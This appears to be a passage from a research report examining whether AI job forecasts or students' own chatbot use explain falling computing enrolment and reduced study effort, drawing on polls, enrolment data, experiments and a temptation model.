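The decline began before Forrester's forecast, so the crash better explains how it started. Fear of offshoring may help explain why it lasted so long. In 2006 the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, reported that the United States had more jobs in information technology than at the height of the boom. It estimated that offshoring would eliminate 2–3% of those jobs a year, a loss that growth elsewhere in the industry could offset. New enrolments were still low a year later. Students may have believed the forecasts, or they may have been slow to notice that employers were hiring again.

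Someone who started a computing degree in 2007 would have graduated around 2011, when smartphones and online services were creating a new hiring boom. Few others were graduating in the subject, so it was a good time to look for work. American computing enrolment has recently begun to fall again, but hiring may not recover this time as it did then.

### How far ahead students look

Economists have long argued about whether students choose careers based on current pay or on what they expect it to be later. In the 1970s Richard Freeman explained booms and busts in engineering with a cobweb model, in which students assume that current salaries will last. Suppose a one-year shortage raises engineers' starting pay from $60,000 to $70,000, and every extra $1,000 attracts 500 more students. Four years later, when the shortage is over, 5,000 additional engineers graduate. If every extra 1,000 graduates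 lower pay by $1,000, starting pay falls to $55,000. Fewer students then choose engineering, and four years later the smaller graduating class pushes starting pay up to $62,500.

Students who looked ahead would have ignored the one-year shortage and avoided the cycle. Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen tested this idea in *The Engineering Labor Market* (2004), using several decades of American data. They found that the number of students entering engineering responded strongly to career prospects, and that students seemed to consider future demand to some extent instead of assuming current salaries would last.

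In a cobweb model, an automation forecast has no effect until pay or hiring changes. If students look ahead, as Ryoo and Rosen found, a forecast they believe can change enrolment while salaries are still high. This lets students adjust before a real decline, but a convincing false forecast can also do harm before pay and hiring data disprove it. Engineering students in those decades mostly had to predict ordinary changes in demand, such as cuts to defence or research spending. They could learn from past cycles, but nobody has yet lived through a period in which machines took over most cognitive work.

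In 2003, students who feared that programming jobs would move to India could instead choose nursing or teaching, where most of the work had to stay in the country. Programming was also still a necessary skill, because the work sent abroad went to people who had learned it. A student in 2026 who believes that AI will take over programming, accounting and law has fewer alternatives. If all three seem equally threatened, the student has no financial reason to switch between them and might choose the one they enjoy most, train for a manual trade or decide against college. Enrolment in any one subject could then stay fairly steady even if students had lost much of their confidence that studying would pay.

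## Majors, enrolment and career plans today

Nearly half of American college students say AI has made them think about changing majors, but far fewer say they have done so. Total enrolment has hardly changed. Computer science is losing students quickly, while some other subjects highly exposed to AI are gaining students.

### What students tell pollsters

The figures that newspapers quote most come from Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, which promotes education after high school. In October 2025 they surveyed 3,801 Americans studying for a bachelor's degree or a two-year associate degree. According to Axios' *AI is making college students change majors*, 14% had thought a great deal about changing their major or field of study because of AI's possible effect on the job market or particular industries, and 33% had thought about it a fair amount, a total of 47%. Gallup's *College Students Weigh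 AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* gives the combined share as 42% among bachelor's students and 56% among associate students. Some press reports gave the 42% as the share of all students.

In the same survey, 16% said they had already changed their major because of AI's potential impact. This figure is hard to take literally. At Loyola Marymount, only about a fifth of students with a declared major change it in their first two years, so if other colleges are similar, AI would have to explain most changes of major in the country. More likely, many students had several reasons and agreed with the one they were asked about. Gallup also recruited respondents from an online panel that people choose to join, so they may not be typical.

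The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American research organisation, points out in *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* that Gallup did not ask whether AI had pushed students away from a subject or attracted them to one. Some people enrol because of AI. In total, 14% of bachelor's students said that preparing for AI and other new technology was an important reason for going to college, and 12% cited concern about AI's effect on the job market.

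The business channel CNBC and the polling company SurveyMonkey ask students and workers similar questions every quarter. In May 2026, SurveyMonkey (2026) reported that 39% of students had considered changing their field of study because of AI; 10% had switched and 29% were still considering it. The August figure was also 39%, but it covered people in school who had considered changing their "field of study or coursework" (SurveyMonkey, 2026), which could include swapping one optional class for another.

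These polls also gave very different results on whether AI has made college less worthwhile: 62% of students said it had in May, but only 33% in August, when 30% said AI had made college more worthwhile. Students are unlikely to have changed their minds that much over one summer, so the difference probably comes from how the question was asked. In August, 37% chose neither answer, so SurveyMonkey may have offered a neutral option then but not in May. Whatever the reason, the 62% alone is weak evidence that students have lost faith in college.

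In autumn 2025, Harvard's Institute of Politics asked Americans aged 18 to 29 in its *Harvard Youth Poll* whether they expected advances in AI "to create more opportunities for you or take away more opportunities from you". 44% expected to lose opportunities and 14% expected to gain them, while the rest expected no change or weren't sure. Pessimists outnumbered optimists by similar margins regardless of education, with a gap of 29 percentage points among college students (45% to 16%), 31 among graduates, and 31 among young people without a degree (42% to 11%).

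Young people without degrees were not much more relaxed about AI than those with degrees, which suggests that young people don't see AI as a threat only to graduate jobs. A student thinking of leaving college has to compare life with a degree and life without one, so the poll gives little reason to expect students to see dropping out as a way to avoid the threat from AI.

None of these questions measures motivation. A student who expects AI to take away opportunities may be studying harder than ever, like some of the computer scientists in Toronto. Students can also think college is worth less than it used to be but still worth attending. In Lumina Foundation and Gallup's *The State of Higher Education 2026* (2026), 93% of students at four-year colleges and 89% at two-year colleges said the degree they were pursuing was worthwhile.

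### Moves towards AI as well as away from it

Students of technology were among the most likely to tell Gallup that they had changed major because of AI, at 25%. Gallup probably sorted students by their current subject, in which case these students moved into technology or from one technical subject to another, and the figure excludes those who left computing for a field such as nursing.

Entrepreneur's *A Growing Number of College Students Are Switching Majors* reports that 26% of the surveyed students who had switched moved into social sciences, 17% into business and 13% into technology. Social science and business lead largely to office jobs, the kind that Amodei and Suleyman said were most at risk. Among workers in SurveyMonkey's August poll who had changed industry because of AI or considered it, 23% favoured technology, media and telecommunications, 22% favoured healthcare, education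 and social assistance, and only 12% favoured construction, skilled trades and utilities.

Students' pessimism does not follow AI exposure closely either. In a SurveyMonkey poll in May, 65% of computer science students and 66% of social science students rated the job market only fair or poor. Among law students the figure was 49%, about the same as in health sciences, even though technology executives have repeatedly said that AI is likely to replace lawyers.

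Counts of majors, and of students who change them, also leave out students who add some AI to what they already study. Taylorville Daily News' *At colleges, the AI boom means everyone wants to dabble*, an Associated Press story from August 2026, describes a psychology student at Virginia Commonwealth University who is taking a minor in AI because she thinks it gives her an edge. At Northwestern University, the number of new computer science majors has begun to shrink, but the department is teaching so many students from other subjects that its chair wants to hire three more professors.

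### Enrolment in exposed degrees

EIG tried to find out whether students as a whole were avoiding subjects exposed to AI. A degree has no exposure score of its own, so the researchers worked one out from the jobs that its graduates used to take:

exposure of a degree = sum over all occupations of (share of the degree's graduates in the occupation × the occupation's exposure score)

Suppose 70% of a subject's graduates become programmers, an occupation with an exposure score of 0.8, and the other 30% become shop managers, with a score of 0.3. The degree's exposure is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.65. EIG used the occupation scores by Eloundou and colleagues, as Brynjolfsson's and Frank's teams did, and census data on workers aged 22 to 27 from 2009 to 2019. Stopping in 2019 excluded any changes in graduates' jobs that AI itself might have caused. EIG then ranked 39 groups of degrees, divided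 them into fifths, and matched them to enrolment figures from the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects records from nearly all American colleges.

Enrolment in the fifth of degrees most exposed to AI was 8% higher in 2025 than in 2017. EIG describes undergraduates as "flocking" to these subjects, but the starting date weakens that claim because students made many of those choices before ChatGPT came out. The change from 2024 to 2025 is a better test. Enrolment in computer and information science fell by 8% in that year, but engineering and business grew, so enrolment in the most exposed group rose slightly overall.

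Across all the degrees, those with higher exposure scores tended to grow more slowly that year. The slope of EIG's line is −17.17, with a standard error of 8.97, so a degree whose score was 0.1 higher grew by about 1.7 percentage points less on average. The estimate is 1.9 standard errors from zero, just short of the roughly two needed for statistical significance at the 5% level. The plausible range for the difference runs from 3.5 points slower growth to almost no difference.

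A result that misses the threshold so narrowly is poor evidence that students are ignoring exposure. It is also weak evidence that they are avoiding exposed subjects, because computing is both highly exposed and shrinking, and one large subject can change the slope of a line fitted to 39 points. The main reason to doubt that exposure itself puts students off is that engineering should also have lost students if they were following exposure scores, but it did not. Students may instead be reacting to layoffs at software companies, or to forecasts like Huang's that singled out programming.

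EIG suggests other reasons why students still choose degrees exposed to AI. Graduates in those subjects earn the most, and there is little agreement yet about how AI is affecting jobs. Most young computer science graduates still work in computing, and the share who do so fell by less than one percentage point from before the pandemic to 2023–24. That figure would not show graduates who are still looking for a first job.

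### The newest figures

The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center has since published spring figures in *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026) and autumn figures in *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Each figure is the change from the same term a year earlier.

| Students | Spring 2026 | Autumn 2026 (preliminary) |
|---|---|---|
| All students | +1.0% | +0.2% |
| All undergraduates | +1.3% | +0.6% |
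| Undergraduates at community colleges | +3.1% | +1.2% |
| Master's students | −1.3% | −3.7% |
| Computing, four-year colleges | −8.4% | −12.4% |
| Computing, two-year colleges | −11.2% | −12.3% |
| Health, four-year colleges | +6.0% to +7.1% | +6.2% |
| Health, two-year colleges | +6.0% to +7.1% | +4.3% |

Total college enrolment rose between 2022 and 2024, although public opinion of college had worsened (Barshay, 2026, *Americans may have soured on college*). More than a million adults who had left college without a degree went back in 2024–25, the second year in a row that the number grew (Whitford, 2026, *More Than a Million Stop-Outs Returned to School in 2024–25*). The share of low-income high school graduates who continue their education within two years rose very slightly (Alonso, 2026, *Share of Low-Income High School Grads Going to College Sees Modest Increase*).

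Enrolment growth slowed to 0.6% in autumn 2026, and the final figures could show a decline. Only about 46% of institutions had reported by October, according to *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth* (Palmer and Knott, 2026). Palmer and Knott put undergraduate growth in the previous year at 2.4%, but the final figure was 1.2%, according to National Student Clearinghouse's *Fall Undergraduate Enrollment Shows Overall Growth Despite Decline at Private Colleges* (2026). A correction of the same size this year would turn the 0.6% growth into a 0.6% fall.

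A small fall in enrolment could have causes other than AI. Undergraduate enrolment among 18-year-olds fell by 0.7%, but there are fewer 18-year-olds to enrol because American births began to decline in 2008. New limits on loans to graduate students took effect this year and may explain some of the fall in master's enrolment. Matthew Holsapple, the Clearinghouse's senior director of research, told reporters that it was too early to tell from the data whether the limits had had an effect.

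The drop in computing enrolment is too large and has lasted too long to be explained by early reporting. It is also probably steeper among new students than the totals suggest. If a department has 100 students in each of four years, the next first-year class has only 52, and no one drops out, total enrolment falls from 400 to 352, or 12%, even though recruitment has almost halved. Some students do drop out, and earlier classes had already begun to shrink, so recruitment may not have fallen that much nationally. It has at some colleges. MarketWatch (2026) reported that Carleton College in Minnesota had 73 computer science majors in its final year and 34 in the year below.

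Some of these students may have chosen a closely related subject instead. By autumn 2025, nearly 80,000 students were studying data science or data analytics, according to the National Student Clearinghouse, and enrolment in both was growing. The federal list of subjects has included them only since 2020. A student who picks data science over computer science may count as a loss to computing while learning much of the same material.

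Enrolment in computing had also grown very fast. At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, the number of computer science undergraduates fell by 17% in 2025, to 555, still nearly twice the 291 enrolled in 2015. Job advertisements for software developers were falling too, so students had a good reason to reconsider computing even if they had never heard a forecast about automation, as they did during the long decline after the dot-com crash.

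There is less sign of a rush into trades. In May, 8% of students told SurveyMonkey that they had switched to a trade job or were actively planning to, and another 24% sometimes thought about it. In spring 2026, enrolment at public two-year colleges that concentrate on vocational courses rose by 2.8%, or 24,000 students, after two years of strong growth. Enrolment at colleges whose students mostly go on to a four-year university rose by 5.5%, or 112,000. If students were abandoning degrees for trades, the vocational colleges would probably be growing faster. But the enrolment figures don't include people who learn a trade through an employer's apprenticeship.

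### Dutch pupils who had not yet chosen

School pupils might respond to AI more freely than college students, who have already committed time and money to a subject. For *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), Alpizar-Chacon, Keuning and colleagues surveyed 410 people studying computing at 23 Dutch schools, colleges and universities in spring 2025. They asked the high-school pupils whether they had considered a degree in computer science or a similar subject, and whether the rise of generative AI had changed that decision.

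Of the 80 pupils who answered, 79% said AI had made no difference, 11% said it had encouraged them and 10% said it had discouraged them. But 22 pupils (27.5%) had once considered computing and no longer did. Even if all eight pupils who said AI had discouraged them were among these 22, at least 14 had lost interest for some other reason. Data on lost interest alone could therefore lead a researcher to overstate AI's effect.

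The sample was small and unusual. The pupils had chosen to take informatics at school, and most thought their teachers were positive or neutral about AI. They answered at about the time of Amodei's first widely reported forecast, before most of the later statements. Of the university students, 59% said they were worried about generative AI, compared with 36% of the school pupils. One student wrote that its rapid progress "makes me feel like I'm studying in a risky field".

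The Dutch result is hard to reconcile with the fall in American computing enrolment. American pupils may hear more about layoffs at technology companies, or opinion may have changed since early 2025. Pupils who already like computing may also be the last to be put off, in which case the American decline could come mostly from students attracted by the salaries. Nobody in either country asked the questions that would test this.

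### Why intentions and enrolment differ

The polls and the enrolment records can both be right. Suppose a university has 1,000 students in subjects highly exposed to AI and 1,000 in other subjects. If 160 students in each group switch to the other because of AI, 16% of students have changed subject, as in Gallup's survey, but each group still has 1,000 students. An accounting student might switch for fear that AI will take over the field, while a history student might switch in order to work with AI. Real moves are unlikely to balance exactly, but the subjects that students in Gallup's survey switched to suggest that at least some moves cancel out.

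Most students who think about changing majors will probably never do it. A student can tell a pollster about a possible change without committing to it, but a third-year student who starts again may have to pay another year of fees. Lumina and Gallup found that 52% of graduates who still had student loans had delayed major life decisions because of them. That finding concerns decisions after college, but someone who has already borrowed for two years of an accounting degree has a similar reason to finish it.

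Gallup interviewed students in October 2025, so those who were still deciding then could not appear in enrolment records until 2026. Some of them may be part of the sharper fall in computing in autumn 2026. The highlights of that autumn's data cover computing and health but not engineering or business, so they don't settle whether students kept choosing exposed degrees, as EIG predicted.

A weak job market can keep enrolment up even as students lose confidence in college, because a shortage of jobs gives people a reason to study, as it did where American factories installed robots. In May, two-thirds of students described the job market as fair or poor, and 56% said AI had made them more pessimistic about it. If AI is now making degrees look less rewarding and entry-level jobs harder to find, the two effects could roughly cancel out, and total enrolment would stay flat.

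### Whether students are studying less

Falling enrolment in computing and rising enrolment in health are evidence that students are choosing different subjects. Evidence that they are studying less would be people leaving college, choosing shorter courses or working less on the courses they take.

Surveys do not show that more students want to leave. In autumn 2025, 33% of enrolled students told Lumina and Gallup that they had considered stopping their course in the past six months. The share was 34% in 2020 and 41% in 2022, when most of the interviews took place before students could have used ChatGPT. Students mainly blamed emotional stress, mental health and cost. Predictions about AI could add to students' stress, but if they were driving many students to leave, the share should have risen since 2022.

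Enrolment in undergraduate certificates, which are shorter than degrees, rose by 10.2% in spring 2026, far more than undergraduate enrolment as a whole. Fear of automation may be one reason, but Lumina and Gallup did not test that. They found that 22% of students on certificate or industry certification programmes had wanted a quicker route to a job. Someone who takes a one-year certificate instead of a bachelor's degree will probably learn less, but someone who would otherwise have taken no course will learn more. Enrolment in bachelor's degrees also rose that spring, so certificates do not seem to be replacing degrees on a large scale.

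Enrolment records can't reveal whether students work less once they are on a course.

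## Separating the message from the use of AI

A student who hands an assignment to a chatbot studies less that evening, whatever they believe about jobs in 2030. If students are working less, chatbot use is the main alternative to the explanation that forecasts have discouraged them, because it requires fewer steps. The student only needs to have a chatbot available when a deadline is close.

Timing does little to separate the effect of the message from the effect of using AI, since chatbots and forecasts about office jobs spread during the same few years. Coursework marks don't help either, because they don't show why students turned to AI. According to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years*, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, analysed more than 500,000 grades and found that the share of top grades in courses with a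 lot of writing or programming had risen by 13 percentage points since ChatGPT's release. The rise came mostly from unsupervised homework, and supervised exams showed no similar gain.

The message and the use of AI can also reinforce each other. An accounting student who hears that AI will make her skills unnecessary may be less willing to spend an hour on a balance sheet that a chatbot can produce in a minute. She uses the chatbot, sees it succeed and concludes that the claim was right. She has also missed an hour's practice, so the next balance sheet will be harder to do alone.

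One of the 13 engineering students in *Why Put in This Much Effort?* thought she would probably fail the course without AI, although she also thought that working alone would give her a better chance of success. She said that AI "diminishes the value of coding", but an interview can't show whether she came to believe this before or after she began to rely on AI. A classmate who rarely used AI also worried that it could easily replace him, so the worry doesn't depend on heavy use.

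### Chinese pupils who started using AI

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), the largest study of AI and schoolwork, covers 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. The researchers obtained exam marks from the local education bureau, along with records of when each pupil opened and submitted homework. In June 2025 the pupils reported the month they first used AI, and about 80% had used it by then. The researchers compared the change in each user's results with the change over the same months among pupils who had never used AI. If users' average score fell from 100 to 80 while non-users' stayed at 100, the estimated effect would be a fall of 20.

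Six months after pupils began using AI, the average time they spent on an assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, and their homework marks had risen by 18%. Their marks in monthly exams, which they sat without AI, had fallen by 20%. Entrance exam marks fell more slowly, but after two years of AI use they were down by 24% for high school and 18% for college.

These results look more like the effect of pupils outsourcing their homework than of despair about the future. A pupil who had given up on school would have little reason to hand in better homework, although AI makes that almost effortless. Among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished their homework in under 50 minutes, while hardly any non-users did. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users got similar exam results.

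If a discouraging message had reached everyone, it should also have lowered the marks of pupils who never used AI. Their marks barely changed, even in classes where many others used it. But these pupils may have paid less attention to news about AI, and the researchers had no data on what anyone believed about jobs.

Some pupils may have lost interest in school first and turned to AI afterwards. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* gives the example of children whose parents leave home to find work, which could both lower their marks and lead them to use AI. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five non-users had a fall of 20% over six months. Few pupils used AI in 2022 and 2023, so if such falls were common for other reasons, many non-users should have had them. This argument works well against ordinary misfortunes but less well against a loss of faith that begins with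 AI itself, because a pupil who discovers what a chatbot can do may start outsourcing homework and doubting the value of the subject in the same week.

The researchers also doubt that differences in intrinsic motivation explain which pupils outsourced their homework to AI, because those pupils had done as well as others in earlier exams. That argument is not very convincing. Before AI, bored pupils still had to do the homework themselves, so they got the practice and could earn the same marks as pupils who enjoyed it. AI may have revealed a difference in motivation that already existed.

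Less time on homework can't easily explain the whole loss. Pupils spent 2.2 to 2.8 fewer hours a week on it, which is only 5–6% of their total study time. They were most likely to use AI for mathematics, but their marks fell furthest in social sciences such as politics and geography. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework is an unusually effective way to learn, and that pupils who outsource it probably outsource other tasks and learn less in class. These data also can't rule out that pupils stopped listening in class because they no longer saw the point.

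The fall in monthly exam marks is 1.4 standard deviations, which is extremely large. The World Bank compares it with a gain of 0.31 from a leading trial of AI tutoring in Nigeria. Part of the difference arises because the fall is measured against the spread of pupils' average marks across seven to nine subjects, which is narrower than the spread in any single subject. By the single-subject standard, the fall is about half as large. Even so, the study is better evidence that heavy outsourcing harms learning than of the size of the harm.

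### Giving up after a few minutes of help

Randomised experiments avoid the problem that people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), American adults solved problems online, and a randomly chosen group had help from GPT-5. The researchers then removed the AI and gave everyone three more problems, which they could skip without penalty. Participants heard nothing about jobs, so a difference between the groups would come from using the tool.

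| Experiment | People analysed | Task | Skipped after using AI | Skipped in control group | Solved after using AI | Solved in control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 305 | Fractions | 20% | 11% | 57% | 74% |
| 2 | 585 | Fractions | 10% | 7% | 71% | 77% |
| 3 | 168 | Reading | 8% | 1% | 76% | 89% |

The first experiment exaggerates the difference. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could get those problems right by copying its answers. The control group lost 43 people and the AI group only six, so more of the weakest participants remained in the AI group. The second experiment, the largest of the three, fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. Its difference in skipping could be due to chance. The evidence that brief AI help makes people solve fewer problems afterwards is therefore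 stronger than the evidence that it makes them give up.

The flyingpenguin blog post *Skinner's AI* objects that the researchers gave the chatbot the correct answers in advance and then took it away without warning. On this view, the experiments measured a reaction to losing the tool rather than a loss of ability. The post is probably right about ability, since people don't forget how to do fractions in fifteen minutes. But a reluctance to work after losing the tool would still matter to students who have to sit exams without it. The experiments can't show how long this reluctance lasts, because participants did the final problems immediately after losing the chatbot. In the fraction experiments, participants were also paid the same regardless of how many problems they solved, whereas students in an exam have a reason to keep trying.

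Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working without help feels more tiring. If so, AI could reduce effort even among students who are certain that a skill is worth learning. In the second experiment, people who mostly asked the chatbot for answers went on to skip 13% of problems, while those who asked for hints skipped 5%. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of person who asks for answers.

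### Students who learned more with AI

AI can also make study time more productive. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students in half the rooms could use AI, and about 70% of them did. Everyone then took a test without AI.

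Students in the rooms that allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on the first test. A week later, on a second test without AI, they were still ahead by 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations), although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Cheating may explain some of the first gain, because students allowed to use AI were also more likely to break the rules during that test. Leaving out those who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

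AI had almost no effect on total study time in this experiment, but the design left little room for one. Most students used the full 35 minutes, and those who finished early still had to stay until near the end of the hour, whereas students working at home can stop when they finish. Students using AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching, and they enjoyed the work more.

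That difference may explain much of the contrast with the Chinese pupils. Suppose, with invented figures, that a student learns 10 facts an hour alone and 12 with AI. In 10 hours, the student would learn 100 facts alone or 120 with AI. But if AI also reduces study time to 7 hours, the student learns only 84. An experiment with fixed hours would show a 20% gain, while a study of ordinary homework would show a 16% loss.

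The way students used AI seemed to matter too. Among the users, 61% only asked it to explain or otherwise work with them, and 9% only had it do the work for them. The second group's essays were rated 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's while they had AI, but slightly below the control group's a week later. That group had only about seven students, so better evidence comes from six experiments that Contractor and Reyes reviewed, in which researchers steered randomly chosen learners towards using the same AI tool more actively, for instance by making it withhold answers. In four of the six, those learners did better in later tests.

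People who put in less effort because they use AI don't always learn less. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2026) taught 2,238 adults five principles of good professional writing. Some then practised by rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool, some practised alone and some didn't practise. Those who used AI typed about a quarter as much as those who practised alone, but the letters they later wrote without it were 0.38 standard deviations better. The advantage was just as large the next day.

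In a later experiment, people who only read a letter that AI had improved gained as much as those who practised with the tool. A good example apparently taught them more than their own attempts. People who practised alone wrote no better the next day than people who hadn't practised at all. AI could therefore reduce their effort without much reducing what they learned. Lira and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a cover letter shows the reader how to write one, whereas the answer to an equation doesn't show how to solve it. The improvement was smaller when people judged which applicant they would rather interview, with 54% choosing letters from the AI group and 50% choosing letters from those who had practised alone.

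### A model of temptation

Students often say that they value learning but find it hard to resist AI. In *Taking the Easy Way Out*, Fudenberg and Levine (2026) model this conflict mathematically for a junior researcher, though the model applies equally well to a student. In each period, the researcher chooses either a short project with an immediate reward or a long one with a larger reward in the next period. A beginner succeeds more often with AI, but can become an expert only by working without it. Experts succeed every time without AI.

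Resisting an immediate reward has a cost, which depends on the best reward within reach. The value of each choice in the current period is:

payoff now − α × (best payoff available now − payoff now)² + discounted payoff next period

The number α measures how hard the researcher finds self-control. Suppose α is 1 and a beginner succeeds 40% of the time alone and 80% of the time with AI. A successful short project is worth 1, and a successful long one is worth 2 after discounting. Without AI, the beginner can expect at most 0.4 immediately. Choosing the long project means giving that up, so its value is 0.4 × 2 − 0.4², or 0.64. Once AI is available, the beginner could expect 0.8 immediately, so the same long project done without AI is worth only 0.4 × 2 − 0.8², or 0.16.

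| Beginner's choice | Value if AI doesn't exist | Value if AI is available |
|---|---|---|
| Short project, alone | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Long project, alone | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Short project, with AI | – | 0.80 |
| Long project, with AI | – | 0.96 |

An impatient beginner does the long project with AI and never becomes an expert. Fudenberg and Levine call this "blowing off". If self-control were somewhat harder, with α between 1.25 and 2.5, the same beginner would do the short project with AI instead, which they call "discouragement".

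A patient beginner refuses AI, because in this example an expert can get 1 in every later period. But having to refuse it makes the beginner worse off. Before AI arrived, the long project was the better unaided choice. Now the short one is, so the beginner also changes projects because of a tool they never use. This "reversal" occurs only if the cost of self-control rises faster than the temptation, as it does when the formula squares the difference. If the cost were proportional to the temptation, AI would lower the value of both unaided projects by the same amount and leave their order unchanged.

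AI can sometimes have the opposite effect and lead a beginner to learn. Suppose the long project yields 5 and α is also 5. Without AI, remaining a beginner is worth 1.2 per period and being an expert is worth only 1, because an expert can always earn 1 immediately and finds that very hard to resist. The beginner therefore prefers not to learn. AI brings the same temptation to beginners and reduces the value of remaining one to 0.8, so a patient beginner now becomes an expert. Fudenberg and Levine call this "encouragement", although the person ends up with 1 instead of 1.2.

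The model does not include forecasts, but they are easy to add. In the first example, if the beginner gives the current period a weight of 4% and all later periods together 96%, refusing AI is worth 0.04 × 0.24 + 0.96 × 1, or about 0.97, slightly more than the 0.96 from using it forever. If the beginner then believes a forecast that expert work will be worth 5% less, refusing is worth only 0.92, and the beginner uses AI. A forecast that would not by itself stop someone from studying could do so when an easy alternative is available.

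This is a theory, not evidence that students behave this way. It also leaves out tutoring, since a person in the basic model either hands the whole task to AI or doesn't use it. The Middlebury students mostly asked AI for explanations, so the model fits them badly.

### An experiment with four groups

Researchers would need to vary both the message and students' use of AI in the same experiment to separate their effects. The trials of messages registered in 2026 don't vary students' access to AI for coursework, and the experiments on AI tools don't include messages to students about jobs.

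Researchers could run the combined experiment with first-year accounting students over six weeks. A randomly chosen half would read a published forecast that AI will soon do most accounting, and the other half would read a text of the same length about the history of the profession. Separately, the researchers would give a chatbot to a randomly chosen half of all the students for their weekly assignments. Everyone would work in supervised rooms without phones. Students could leave when they liked, because a fixed session would hide any fall in study time.

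After each assignment, all four groups could do optional exercises without AI, and the computers would record how long each student worked on them. Two weeks after the course, everyone would take a supervised test without AI. The researchers would announce the test at the start of the course, so that students knew they would have to work without the chatbot, and would pay for correct answers, so that students who gave up would earn less.

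The table gives invented figures for the average hours of unaided study in each group.

| What reduces effort | History text, no AI | Forecast, no AI | History text, AI | Forecast, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the message | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Only the tool | 10 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Both, separately | 10 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Both, reinforcing each other | 10 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| The message, but only when AI is available | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 |

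The students who read the forecast but have no chatbot are the most informative group, because they can't outsource their work. If they study less than the students who read about history without a chatbot, the message has an effect even without AI use. In the fourth row, the forecast reduces study time by two hours without AI and by four hours with it, and the extra two hours are the reinforcement.

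Test scores matter as much as hours of practice. Students with AI have learned more per hour if they practise less but score just as well, as the people writing cover letters did. If students who read the forecast practise less and also score lower, the forecast has reduced their learning as well as their effort.

Using the chatbot could itself change what students believe, so the researchers should ask everyone, before and after the six weeks, how much they expect accounting skills to pay. If that estimate falls among students who had AI but read only about history, then using the tool has changed their beliefs too, and convenience alone does not explain the hours they lost. A fifth group could watch AI complete the assignments without being able to use it, which would help to separate the effect of seeing what AI can do from the effect of letting it do the work.

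About 800 students would be enough to reliably detect an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations from either the message or the tool. Detecting a reinforcing effect of the same size would take about 3,100, because it is a difference between two uncertain differences. As in the Michigan trial, the students would also keep hearing forecasts and using AI outside the experiment.
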